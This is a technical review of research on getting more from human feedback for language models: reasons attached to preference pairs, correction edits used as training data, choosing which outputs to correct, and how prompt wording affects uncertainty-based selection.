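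loss = DPO loss − γ log π(r | x, A preferred to B),

where γ sets how much the reason counts. The second term is ordinary next-token training on the text of the reason.

On the Orca dataset, DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to reach a 60% win rate against the starting model, with GPT-4o as the judge. When reasons were added to the pairs, 3,000 were enough, and more pairs raised the win rate above 66%. Responses were also shorter, averaging 364 in length compared with 2,021 for DPO. Many of the reasons were that a response was concise, so they may have helped mainly by making one widely shared preference explicit.

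The model learned faster from general reasons for preferring one response to another, such as that it is clearer, than from detailed reasons about the particular pair. Just and colleagues suggest this is because general reasons hold for many pairs, so the model can apply what it learns from one pair to the next.

Irrelevant reasons were probably worse than none. When Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons so that each described the wrong pair, the resulting model lost 99% of its comparisons with a model trained on the original reasons. A model trained with ordinary DPO, which uses no reasons, lost only about 60% of its comparisons with that same model.

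Language models with three to eight billion parameters wrote all of these reasons at almost no cost. Human reasons are far more expensive. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, annotators watched a replay of each comparison and explained their thinking aloud, which took roughly five times as long as the 57-second comparison itself. Collecting 3,000 comparisons with reasons this way would take about 285 hours, while 9,000 without reasons would take 143. If human reasons saved as many comparisons as the machine-written ones did, each would have to take less than two minutes to save time overall. A short general reason might be quick enough.

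Spoken reasons can still be useful for modeling a particular annotator. *PERSONAJUDGE* gives a language model some of a person's past judgments and asks it to predict new ones. Adding the person's reasons raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. This helped more than increasing the number of past judgments from four to eight, which added only 0.3 points on harmlessness and nothing on helpfulness. But on average, the predictions were not significantly better than always guessing the person's most common answer.

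### Learning from mistakes without an explanation

Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* that models often do better without explanations of errors. In one of their examples, a wrong solution to a problem about cookies multiplies 20 cookies by 20 calories to get 400 calories per bag, then divides by four bags and answers 100. The explanation would be that the solution should have multiplied by the number of bags.

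One study compared three kinds of prompt, each with eight solved problems. The first contained only correct solutions, the second paired each correct solution with a wrong one and an explanation of the mistake, and the third gave the same pairs without the explanations. The study tested seven models on four mathematics datasets, with tasks that included solving new problems, correcting wrong solutions and judging whether a solution was right.

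Leaving out the explanations gave better results in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. The average gain was 1.9 points on solving problems, 2.2 on correcting solutions and 6.2 on judging them. Prompts with unexplained mistakes also did better than prompts with only correct solutions in 85% of cases. Prompt length doesn't explain this advantage, which remained in over 80% of cases when Alazraki and colleagues added six more correct solutions to the correct-only prompts to match the length.

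The models seemed to infer the explanations themselves. Four experts used a scale from 0 to 2 to rate 300 explanations that the models wrote when judging solutions. The average rating was 1.01 after prompts with sample explanations, 0.98 after prompts with unexplained mistakes, and 0.68 after prompts with only correct solutions.

The prompts in the mathematics study left out only the explanation of what went wrong, since the correct solutions still contained step-by-step reasoning. In mathematics, a model can often find the error by comparing two worked solutions. Two open-ended responses may differ in many ways, and nothing in them shows which difference decided the annotator's choice. This may be why reasons helped in the experiments of Just and colleagues. GPT-4 wrote the explanations in the mathematics study, and the models saw them only in prompts, so the result may not hold for expert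 explanations or for fine-tuning.

A developer with a mathematics answer key should spend human time on correct solutions and use weaker models to generate incorrect ones. Alazraki and colleagues generated their incorrect solutions this way and identified them by checking the final answer.

### When a rationale is worth several labels

Asking for a rationale is worthwhile if an answer that includes one replaces enough plain answers to make up for the extra effort of writing it. Few studies measure both the extra effort and the number of plain answers replaced.

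*ER-Test* (2022) timed 178 crowd workers on short film reviews. They took 141 seconds to label a review as positive or negative, 110 seconds to highlight the words that supported a label they already had, and 263 seconds to do both. A budget of 48 hours of labor would cover 1,229 reviews with labels only, or 657 with labels and highlights. Training then pushed the model to rely on the highlighted words. At the larger time budgets, the smaller set with highlights improved accuracy more than the larger set without them.

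*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) asks annotators to mark the important region of an image. It prices a label at 1.2 cents and estimates that marking a region costs 3.6 cents, based on the cost of drawing a box. Adding regions cut the number of images needed by a factor of at least three, and by as much as ten when the dataset was very small. An image with both a label and a region costs 4.8 cents, the same as four labels, so a threefold reduction would raise the total cost by a third and a tenfold reduction would lower it by 60%.

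| Rationale | Cost of an explained answer, in plain answers | Plain answers it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words in film reviews | 1.9 | More than 1.9 at larger budgets |
| Marked regions in images | 4 | 3 to 10 |
| Reasons for preference comparisons | About 6 | About 3 |

The last row is only a rough guide because it combines the time for spoken human reasons with the benefit of machine-written ones. Annotation time also rises quickly with the length of the text and the thoroughness of the rationale. For *ERASER* (2019), annotators marked all the evidence for an answer in each document. This took five minutes for a film review, 21 minutes for a longer passage, and 31 minutes and $13 in expert pay for a medical article.

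Highlights are most valuable when labels alone would let a model learn the wrong rule. In *ER-Test*, highlighting every training review left accuracy on similar reviews at about 94%, but raised it from 89.8% to 95.5% on longer film reviews from another source. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have missed this benefit. A ready-made list of emotional words, applied to every review, raised accuracy on the longer reviews to 95.8% without anyone highlighting individual reviews. But such lists did worse than individual highlights on most tests of specific language skills.

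*ER-Test* got better results from highlighting reviews on which the model spread importance thinly over many words than from highlighting those whose labels it was least confident about. Thinly spread importance is a sign that the model had no clear reason for its answer. With highlights on 5% of the training reviews, this rule scored 96.5% on the longer film reviews, compared with 93.2% for the least-confident rule and 92.4% for random choice. With highlights on 50%, the least-confident rule fell to 76.7% and varied widely between runs, while random choice scored 89.8%.

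The evidence for the better rule is still limited. Highlighting 5% of the reviews often worked better than highlighting 15% or 50%, and *ER-Test* does not explain why. No rule consistently beat random choice on the tests of specific language skills.

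## Choosing what to correct in a model's output

A correction shows where a response went wrong, which a preference comparison does not, and a rewrite also shows how to fix it. Correcting a pseudo-label or an AI preference label only replaces one answer with another. For free text, the developer also has to decide how much a person should rewrite, how to train on the result, and which outputs are worth correcting.

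### One edit, three kinds of training data

Suppose a user asks for a message saying that Friday's meeting has moved to Monday at 10. The model gets the time wrong, and the user fixes it:

- Before: Our Friday meeting will take place on Monday at noon.
- After: Our Friday meeting will take place on Monday at 10.

The developer can treat the corrected message as a written response and fine-tune the model to produce it. The two versions also form a preference pair, with the corrected one preferred. The size of the edit can serve as a reward too. The user replaced one word in ten, so the edit size is 0.1, and reinforcement learning can train the model to write drafts that need smaller edits.

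The three uses emphasize different words. In supervised fine-tuning, the model had already written nine of the ten target words. In DPO, those nine words cancel because the probability of a response is the product of its words' probabilities, and the first nine factors are the same for both versions. The loss therefore depends only on the probabilities of "10" and "noon". Words after an edit don't cancel exactly, because they follow different text. Two messages written independently would differ in many more places.

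Human corrections also have faults. In *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), a study of machine translation, corrected translations scored 2.1 points higher on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation. But the editors sometimes rewrote more than necessary, and they missed errors of meaning when the sentence also had more obvious mistakes. Annotators who only marked the wrong words were less likely to overcorrect.

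### Marking faults and letting the model repair them

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* has people mark the faults and leaves the rewriting to the model. Three annotators marked 100 responses in a pilot, and their comments became a checklist of 39 reasons for liking or disliking a passage, such as wordiness. Four new annotators then read pairs of long responses from Llama-3.1-8B. They highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked the reasons, and chose the better response. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per response.

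The same Llama model then rewrote each response one disliked span at a time, from left to right. Each rewrite forms a preference pair with the version before it, so 277 responses gave 1,303 pairs. The table compares ways of using this data. Elo scores put the results of pairwise contests on a single scale.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1383 | 1355 |
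| Final rewrites, as written responses | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons of two responses | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original against first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original against final rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Successive versions, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Successive versions, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

The 169-point lead of successive versions over ordinary comparisons corresponds to a win rate of about 73% on the usual Elo scale. The human scores come from only 263 judgments on 40 prompts. The advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points. The 22-point lead of successive versions over pairs of originals and final rewrites is not statistically significant.

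Fine-tuning on the final rewrites alone did not improve the model, so the benefit came from contrasting the versions. The position of the edits may also matter. With 277 pairs in each set, edits sampled from all parts of the responses worked better than first edits alone, and clearly better when GPT-4 was the judge.

Very similar pairs can also make training fail. DPO sometimes failed catastrophically on pairs of successive versions, so the edit-based models used a related loss designed for such pairs. DPO worked best for ordinary comparisons.

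The full procedure took annotators 455 seconds per pair of responses, only 9% longer than a comparison alone. The spoken reasons in *PERSONAJUDGE* added far more time. Annotators presumably spend most of the time reading two long answers and forming an opinion. Marking a single response might take less time, since the annotator would read half as much, but the study did not test this.

Annotators agreed moderately on which response was better but hardly at all on which exact spans to mark. They were not asked to mark every fault, so two annotators could mark different passages and both be right.

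### Separate people for feedback and editing

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also used human-written repairs, but had different people comment on a response and edit it. Three to five annotators each wrote two to ten sentences about a response, beginning with a rating from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Wang and colleagues kept the three comments whose ratings agreed most and gave them to someone else, who edited the response. More than 7,000 people took part, and the final dataset contains 14,461 edited responses.

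Early on, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Their edits shortened responses by an average of 122 characters, while edits that followed the feedback added about 32. Wang and colleagues suspect these editors found deleting text easier than writing it. The researchers had the tasks redone and kept the bad edits as examples of what to avoid.

They then trained one 70-billion-parameter model to write feedback and another to edit. After supervised fine-tuning, the editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the feedback described clear faults. The human editors had not done this. The model probably did so because the training loss counts every token, and human edits keep most of the original tokens. In the meeting example, a model that copied the draft would get nine words out of ten right.

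To remove the shortcut, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer good edits over both edits that ignored the feedback and unchanged copies. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the copying but had little effect on benchmarks. The score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 86.4 to 87.0, well within the margin of error, while the score on the easier AlpacaEval fell from 64.4 to 62.8.

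Written feedback helped only on harder prompts. Without reinforcement learning, an editing model trained with feedback scored 86.4 on Arena Hard, compared with 84.5 for one trained without feedback and 85.0 for the unedited responses. On AlpacaEval, the model trained with feedback scored 64.4 and the one trained without it scored 67.4. A developer with simple tasks could therefore skip the feedback and pay only for the edits.

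### When each use of an edit works best

Users of writing and coding assistants often correct a draft without pay because they need the result. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) find that which of the three uses of these edits works best depends on how close users bring the draft to an ideal response.

Let D be the distance between the starting model's responses and the ideal ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let γ be the lowest probability that a user turns a draft into the best possible response. Fine-tuning on the edited text imitates whatever users leave behind, so

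distance after training ≤ (1 − γ)D + sampling error.

Collecting more edits reduces the sampling error but not the other term. If D is 0.6, the remaining distance is at most 0.06 when γ is 0.9, but it could be as much as 0.48 when users make only small repairs and γ is 0.2.

Preference training avoids this limit because it needs only the direction of each change. Misra and colleagues assume that users change y into y′ more often than the reverse, in proportion to how much more probable y′ is under the ideal model. The edited pairs then follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which responses that need less editing score higher. The number of edits required for training depends on coverage, meaning how well the pairs represent the responses a newly trained model might give.

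Training on edit costs instead requires that the costs be easy to predict from the draft, and that the starting model already give good responses often enough for the developer to learn their edit costs.

| Use of the edit | When it should work best |
|---|---|
| Written response | Users repair nearly everything, or the drafts are already close to ideal |
| Preference pair | Users make partial improvements, and the pairs have good coverage |
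| Reward | The other two conditions fail, but costs are simple to predict and the starting model sometimes writes good drafts |

Misra and colleagues tested the first two uses on summaries and emails. Qwen3 32B simulated users with hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a formal greeting. A strong user edited a draft to meet all of these preferences, while a weak user met only a random few. After training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 or 20,000 edits, they measured how much a strong user still changed in its drafts. The table gives the edit distance relative to draft length, where lower is better.

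| Training | Summaries, strong / weak user's edits | Emails, strong / weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.51 / 0.49 |
| Written responses | 0.54 / 0.93 | 0.42 / 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 / 0.83 | 0.34 / 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 / 0.36 | 0.34 / 0.49 |
| Switching among the three trained models | 0.28 / 0.44 | 0.42 / 0.37 |

The results for summaries fit the theory. Fine-tuning on written responses worked well with a strong user's edits but barely at all with a weak user's, where DPO did better. For emails, however, DPO did better with both kinds of user. DPO models also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off the repetition before measuring, but DPO on the strong user's edits still produced worse summaries than no training.

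Adding the two losses gave by far the best summaries. Switching among trained models is a hedge for developers who don't know what kind of edits they have. For each new task, the system picks the model with the lowest

average edit cost so far − α√(log t / N),

where t is the number of tasks so far, N is how often the system has used that model, and α sets how much to explore. The subtracted term gives rarely used models another chance. Either way of combining the methods had a worst-case gap of 0.16 to the best method, compared with 0.58 for written responses alone and 0.87 for DPO alone. The pattern held when a different model played the user.

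Misra and colleagues did not run the reward method, because the cautious cost estimate in their theory is impractical to compute. Unlike real users, each of their simulated users had a fixed list of preferences and no private facts about the task, so a model could in principle learn to write whatever the user wanted.

### Edits that make poor targets

Suppose the user had changed the meeting message to end "at 10 in Room 4", although the request never mentioned a room. The edit is correct and useful to the team. But a model trained on many such edits could learn to make up room numbers.

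Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, found this problem in medicine. They studied 30,000 notes that an AI product drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients, and estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition that the model's inputs do not support. These additions are not necessarily mistakes, because a clinician may have seen a new test result or spoken to a colleague.

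The notes are confidential, so the training experiments used 5,821 hospital admissions from a public research database. Three small models each drafted a summary of the patient's stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's own summary. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of these simulated edits and judged all of them reasonable.

Jeong and colleagues classify edits by three distinctions:

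- Clinical edits change medical content, while others change only format or style.
- Grounded edits have support in the records given to the model, while ungrounded ones do not.
- Global edits would suit most clinicians, while personal ones reflect an individual's habits, such as a liking for bullet points.

Training on the raw edits made the summaries more like clinicians' summaries but less faithful to the records. The table shows the overlap of medical terms with the clinician's summary, from 0 to 1, and a rating of factual accuracy against the records, from 1 to 5.

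| Model | Term overlap, before / after | Accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.23 / 0.36 | 2.32 / 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 / 0.38 | 3.39 / 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 / 0.36 | 2.92 / 1.95 |

A developer who measured only similarity to the clinicians' summaries would have counted all three runs as successes.

GPT-5.5 splits the changes between two versions of a draft into single edits, each with one purpose, and classifies them against the records. The filter then reverses the unwanted edits by deleting insertions, restoring deletions and putting back replaced words, so that only the usable corrections remain in the draft.

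After the filter removed ungrounded edits, training still brought most of the gain in similarity to the clinicians' summaries, with little or no loss of accuracy. As the filter removed a larger share of these edits, faithfulness rose steadily, while similarity hardly changed. The filtered summaries were also longer than the originals. Qwen's grew from 109 words to 220, which gave it more chances to make unsupported statements.

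Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on raw edits. The model trained without ungrounded edits did better than the untrained model in three cases, equally well in six and worse in one. The model trained without ungrounded or personal edits did better than the untrained model in five cases, equally well in one and worse in four. Ten cases are too few to choose between the filters, but personal edits may contain useful information.

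The classifier may also explain the weaker result for personal edits. It agreed with experts on 75% of clinical labels and 78% of grounded labels for Gemma's drafts, but on only 13 of 25 labels for whether an edit was global or personal. The experts were unanimous on only 16 of those 25. Some edits may also have looked ungrounded only because the database lacked a record that the clinician had seen.

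### Which outputs to send for correction

Filtering improves edits after they have been collected, but a developer has to choose which outputs to correct before paying for the corrections. HelpSteer3 excluded responses that most annotators had rated either perfectly helpful or not helpful, because the former had nothing to fix and the latter needed a complete rewrite. This rule saves editing time but not reading time, since several people have to rate each response first. Wang and colleagues did not compare it with random selection.

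Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, work out a rule that needs no prior human rating. A reviewer either confirms a response or changes it. The developer wants to miss as few needed changes as possible, while limiting the share of reviews that end in confirmation and staying within the annotation budget. The best policy is to send a response when

probability of an edit > α + β × cost of review.

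With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a short answer with a cost of 1 needs an edit probability above 0.4, while a long derivation with a cost of 4 needs one above 0.7.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the probability and sees the outcome only for responses that somebody reviewed. The method, called EDIT, therefore raises α when reviewers confirm too many responses, sets β for each batch to fit the budget, and retrains its estimate on the new outcomes. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that the average share of confirmations stays close to the chosen limit even if the stream of responses changes. With their settings and 250 batches, this average can exceed the limit by at most 4.4 percentage points.

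They tested the method on mathematics, science and factual questions. Each batch contained ten responses from Llama-3.3-70B, and the reviewer could see up to five. They compared four ways of choosing which responses to review: a small learned score, probabilities estimated by Llama, random scores, and a prompt asking Llama to pick from the whole batch. The learned score ended with the lowest share of missed edits on all four benchmarks, although its text encoder has only 22.7 million parameters.

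This advantage may partly come from repetition. The batches drew responses with replacement from a fixed pool, and MATH-500 has only 500 problems. Across 2,500 draws, each response would appear at least five times on average, so the learned score could have adapted to particular items. The reviewer was also simulated, and a response counted as needing an edit if its benchmark answer was wrong. A person who checked 200 cases agreed with this measure 96.5% of the time, but all of these questions had a reference answer. Essays and emails have no reference answer, and a reviewer could always find a word to change in them.

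The rule counts every edit equally, but likely edits are not always valuable. It would prioritize the hopeless responses that HelpSteer3 excluded. In a hospital, it could also prioritize notes to which clinicians often add facts the model never received. Estimating the probability of an edit grounded in the model's input would suit training better, though nobody has tested this.

### Active learning when a correction is a cost

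In interactive annotation, the model suggests a label for each item, and a person approves or corrects it. Every item gets a checked label in the end, so the aim is to need as few corrections as possible. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *ARAIDA*, improve the suggestions by looking up similar items that people have already labeled. The final suggestion is

λ × model's prediction + (1 − λ) × neighbors' prediction,

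where λ falls when the model has often been wrong on similar items.

The average gain of 11.02% that Huang and colleagues report is a relative gain in the accuracy of the suggestions, though they describe it as a reduction in human corrections. For one small model on film reviews, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 79.3%, a relative gain of 13%, while the share of suggestions needing correction fell from 29.8% to 20.7%, a relative drop of 31%.

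They also tested whether annotators should see the most uncertain items first. The table shows the percentage of correct suggestions without the lookup, averaged over dataset sizes from 1,000 to 5,000 items.

| Task | Small models, random / uncertain first | Fine-tuned LLaMa2-7B, random / uncertain first |
|---|---|---|
| Word relations, WN18RR | 50.4 / 47.8 | 58.2 / 59.3 |
| Word relations, Freebase | 32.5 / 26.9 | 53.1 / 55.4 |
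| Film reviews, IMDB | 70.2 / 67.0 | 94.1 / 95.1 |
| Film reviews, SST-5 | 36.0 / 35.2 | 46.8 / 47.5 |

Active learning made the small models' suggestions less accurate on every task and slightly improved the fine-tuned language model's. Huang and colleagues suspect that the small models needed more data to learn from difficult items. An uncertain item is also more likely to need correcting, so showing it early helps only if the model learns enough from it to avoid more than one later mistake. A pre-trained model may learn that much from a single correction more often than a small one does. The experiment used stored labels and counted every correction equally, although some mistakes take a person much longer to notice and fix than others.

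Few studies directly compare rules for selecting which outputs to correct. Mirrokni and colleagues compared several rules, but they counted the edits found and did not train a model on them. Huang and colleagues measured training effects, but for category labels. In *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Kreutzer and Riezler (2019) had a translation system learn when to request a full correction, request only error markings or learn from its own output, depending on the human effort required. They found that mixing the three was a promising alternative to active learning, but their system chose the kind of feedback and not which translations most needed it. None of these studies trained language models on sets of rewritten responses that were chosen by different rules and took equal human effort to produce, so the evidence for any particular rule is still the number of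 faults it finds.

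## How prompt wording and unstable uncertainty change the choice

Many selection rules are based on the probability a language model assigns to an answer, and rewording the prompt can change that probability. The developer may then send different items to annotators, even though the model and the pool are the same.

Early work measured the problem as a change in accuracy. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 experiment in which changing the order of the examples in a prompt could reduce accuracy on sentiment analysis almost to chance. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites a finding that formatting alone can change accuracy by up to 76 points. A developer choosing queries is mainly concerned with whether rewording changes which items look most uncertain.

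### Three questions under three wordings

Suppose a developer has three yes-or-no questions and can label only one. The table shows the probability a model gives to "yes" for each question under three wordings of the same instruction.

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Average | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.817 | 0.036 |
| Q2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.767 | 0.016 |
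| Q3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.717 | 0.001 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the question whose probability is nearest 0.5. It picks Q1 under wording A, Q2 under B and Q3 under C. If the probabilities are averaged across wordings first, it picks Q3. Choosing the question whose probabilities differ most across wordings selects Q1.

The variance of a yes-or-no answer splits into variation within each wording and variation between wordings. If p is the probability under one wording and p̄ the average over all of them, then

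p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The total variation for Q1 is 0.150, of which 0.114 is within wordings and 0.036 is between them, so wording accounts for 24% of it. For Q3, wording accounts for less than 1%.

Averaging assumes that the three wordings are equally good ways to ask and that their differences are noise. Q3 is then the best choice because the model only slightly favors "yes" with every wording. Q3 could still be a poor use of money if people are divided on it too, since its uncertainty would then be aleatoric.

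A developer who chooses Q1 assumes that the disagreement comes from a gap in the model's knowledge that a label can fill. Kung and colleagues made a similar assumption when they chose training tasks by prompt uncertainty. But the disagreement may instead come from unclear wording in A, in which case the developer should rewrite it instead of paying for an answer. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) also treats variation between prompt templates as reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty, but the methods it describes reduce it by finding a better template, so this kind of uncertainty doesn't necessarily call for more labels.

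### Sensitivity and consistency

Errica and colleagues define two measures of how a classifier responds to rewording. Both start from p̄(c | x), the probability of class c for item x averaged over many wordings. With C classes, the sensitivity of an item is

S(x) = −Σ p̄(c | x) log p̄(c | x) / log C,

which runs from 0 to 1. Consistency compares two items, x and x′, that belong to the same true class:

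consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p̄(c | x) − p̄(c | x′)|.

Suppose two emails are both complaints. With 30 different wordings of the prompt, the model calls one a complaint 27 times and the other 15 times. Their sensitivities are 0.47 and 1, and their consistency is 0.6.

A developer can compute sensitivity for a whole pool because it requires no labels. Consistency requires the true classes, so it cannot guide the first queries, but it can indicate whether to improve the prompt or add labels. If both measures are high, rewording the prompt causes similar mistakes throughout a class, and Errica and colleagues recommend improving the prompt. If consistency is low, the classifier itself may be at fault, and more labels are a more plausible remedy.

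The sensitivity formula takes the entropy of an average, which combines variation within and between wordings. For the probabilities in the table, it gives Q3 the highest score, 0.86, although Q3's probabilities hardly change with the wording. Errica and colleagues avoided most of this problem by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer almost every time, so variation in its answers comes mostly from the wording.

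At temperature zero, however, the model would answer "yes" to all three questions under every wording, so their measured sensitivity would be zero. A test that only counts changed answers can therefore make the model look perfectly stable even when each wording would select a different question for annotation.

A few labeled examples in the prompt sometimes reduce sensitivity. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, adding one solved example for each of the two classes lowered average sensitivity from 0.157 to 0.048 for Llama 3 70B and from 0.195 to 0.046 for Mixtral. The same change raised Mixtral's sensitivity from 0.112 to 0.142 on a task that sorts scientific papers by field.

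### Sampling across paraphrases

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, apply the variance split to free-text answers. They embed each answer and sum the variance across the embedding dimensions. In the main experiment, they asked GPT-3.5 to answer 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They kept the number of sampled answers fixed and varied the number of paraphrases those answers were divided among.

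The table shows how well the total variance separated wrong answers from right ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so random scores would give 50%.

| Dataset | 6 answers, one wording | 6 answers, six wordings | 12 answers, one wording | 12 answers, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 79.0% | 84.9% | 83.5% | 86.4% |
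| Natural Questions | 66.8% | 69.6% | 69.2% | 72.0% |

One answer to each of six wordings worked at least as well as 12 answers to a single wording, so paraphrasing halved the number of answers needed. Paraphrasing also did not reduce accuracy, whereas raising the temperature improved the uncertainty scores but made the answers less accurate.

Cox and colleagues describe the gain as better calibration. Calibration usually means that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, which AUROC does not measure. But a selection rule mainly depends on ranking answers correctly by confidence, so AUROC is the more relevant measure here.

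Post-training seems to make the problem worse. With 12 answers to one wording of each TriviaQA question, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored 87.5% and the chat version, which Meta trained further with human feedback, scored 79.2%. Spreading the 12 answers over six wordings raised the chat version's score to 83.6% but barely changed the base version's score, which was 88.1%.

Cox and colleagues also calculated how much of the total variance lies between wordings. With six answers to each of two wordings, they would expect about 17% from a model that ignores wording. On TriviaQA, the share was 34% for the base version and 38% for the chat version. On Natural Questions, it was about 26% and 32%. Both versions were therefore sensitive to wording, the chat version somewhat more so. The comparison covers only one pair of small, old models. The chat version was also trained on written responses,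 so human preference judgments may not explain the difference between the versions.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs*, a 2025 study, found that larger and instruction-tuned models tended to shift their probabilities more when the wording changed. But a large shift does not always change the order much. One base Qwen model's probabilities moved a long way, yet their rank correlation across paraphrases was above 0.73. The average correlation was below 0.2 for every other model.

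### Uncertainty that more examples could remove

In-context learning has the same need to separate a lack of examples from a real tie, but there is no committee of trained models to compare. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, instead test how much the model's prediction would change if it had one more solved example:

1. The model predicts the answer y to a test question, given the labeled examples D in its prompt.
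2. The system writes an auxiliary question z, often by rephrasing the test question, and the model predicts its answer u.
3. The system adds z to the prompt with each possible answer in turn, and the model predicts y again.
4. The average entropy of these new predictions, weighted by the probability of each u, is an upper bound on the aleatoric uncertainty.
5. The system tries several auxiliary questions and keeps the lowest bound.

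Subtracting the bound from the original entropy gives a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty:

epistemic uncertainty ≥ H(y | D) − Σ p(u) H(y | D, z, u).

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693. If a "yes" to the auxiliary question raises that probability to 0.9 and a "no" lowers it to 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.325 either way. At least 0.368 of the original uncertainty is then epistemic, which is also the BALD score for a committee split between 0.9 and 0.1. If the probability stays at 0.5 after either answer, no epistemic uncertainty is detected with this auxiliary question.

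The bounds hold only if the model behaves like a consistent Bayesian learner, whose predictions don't depend on the order of the examples. Language models don't behave this way, so Jayasekera and colleagues shuffle the examples several times and average the predictions. They also discard any auxiliary question that changes the average prediction before its answer is known. These steps bring the model closer to Bayesian behavior but don't guarantee it.

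One test was a game with five buttons, one of which paid out more often than the others. Choosing a button is like choosing a query, because each press uses a turn and provides information. The player added a bonus to buttons with uncertain payouts. Basing the bonus on epistemic variance instead of total variance reduced losses in the worst runs in all six settings, and average losses in four of the six. With total variance, the player kept being drawn to buttons that were merely unpredictable.

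The method was less reliable at detecting questions from an unfamiliar dataset. Epistemic uncertainty beat total uncertainty in four of six pairings, but its AUROC was below the 50% expected from guessing in three. Jayasekera and colleagues did not use the scores to decide which examples to label. Doing so would take a lot of computation, about 300 predictions per item with 20 auxiliary questions, two possible answers and five orders of the examples.

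### How much sensitivity comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid marking of answers. A program that expects "B" may reject a response that gives the text of option B, and one prompt wording may produce more such responses than another.

One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options, but only 0.5 points when a language model judged whether the written answer matched the correct one. Using the language model as judge also made the ranking of four open models much more stable, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

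This is strong evidence against the largest claims about accuracy, but a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness changed at least once on 27% of the questions overall, and on 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a hard science test. On ARC-Challenge, it changed on 14% of the questions for Gemma-2, whose average accuracy had barely moved because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

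The rigid method can also distort the choice of queries directly, because entropy and margin sampling use the same option probabilities. Suppose that, with one wording, a model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 and "Yes" and "No" 0.05 each. A rule that compares only "Yes" and "No" would give each 0.5 after rescaling and send the question to an annotator, although the model was confident. Adding up the probabilities of words with the same meaning would correct this. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) warns that uncertainty over words is not necessarily uncertainty over meaning.

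Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the judges themselves, using 25 language models and 880 items with human labels. Each judge saw an item under two wordings of the instruction, and twice under each wording. Let J₁ be the share of items with the same verdict under different wordings, and J₂ the share with the same verdict when the identical prompt is repeated. The effect of rewording is

J₁ − J₂,

so random variation in a judge's answers does not count as sensitivity to wording.

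| Task | Possible verdicts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | −5.7 points |
| Better of two responses | A or B | −4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | −3.4 points |

The verdicts came from small fixed sets, so rigid marking cannot easily explain these changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues set two points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. After they allowed for similarities between models from the same developer, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded that threshold. Much of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, as the loss fell to 7.4 points when they reduced the ratings to high and low. They also excluded results from judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time, because a noisy judge has little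 agreement left to lose and so can look misleadingly stable.

Other results suggest that many probabilities change little when prompts are reworded. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty*, which used 24 scenarios, paraphrases kept the model's distribution within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases in one test and 100% in another. Reordering preserved the distribution less reliably. Small shifts do little harm to a selection rule, because swapping two items with nearly equal scores hardly changes the value of the labels. Large shifts, such as the move from 0.55 to 0.95 for Q1, are damaging.

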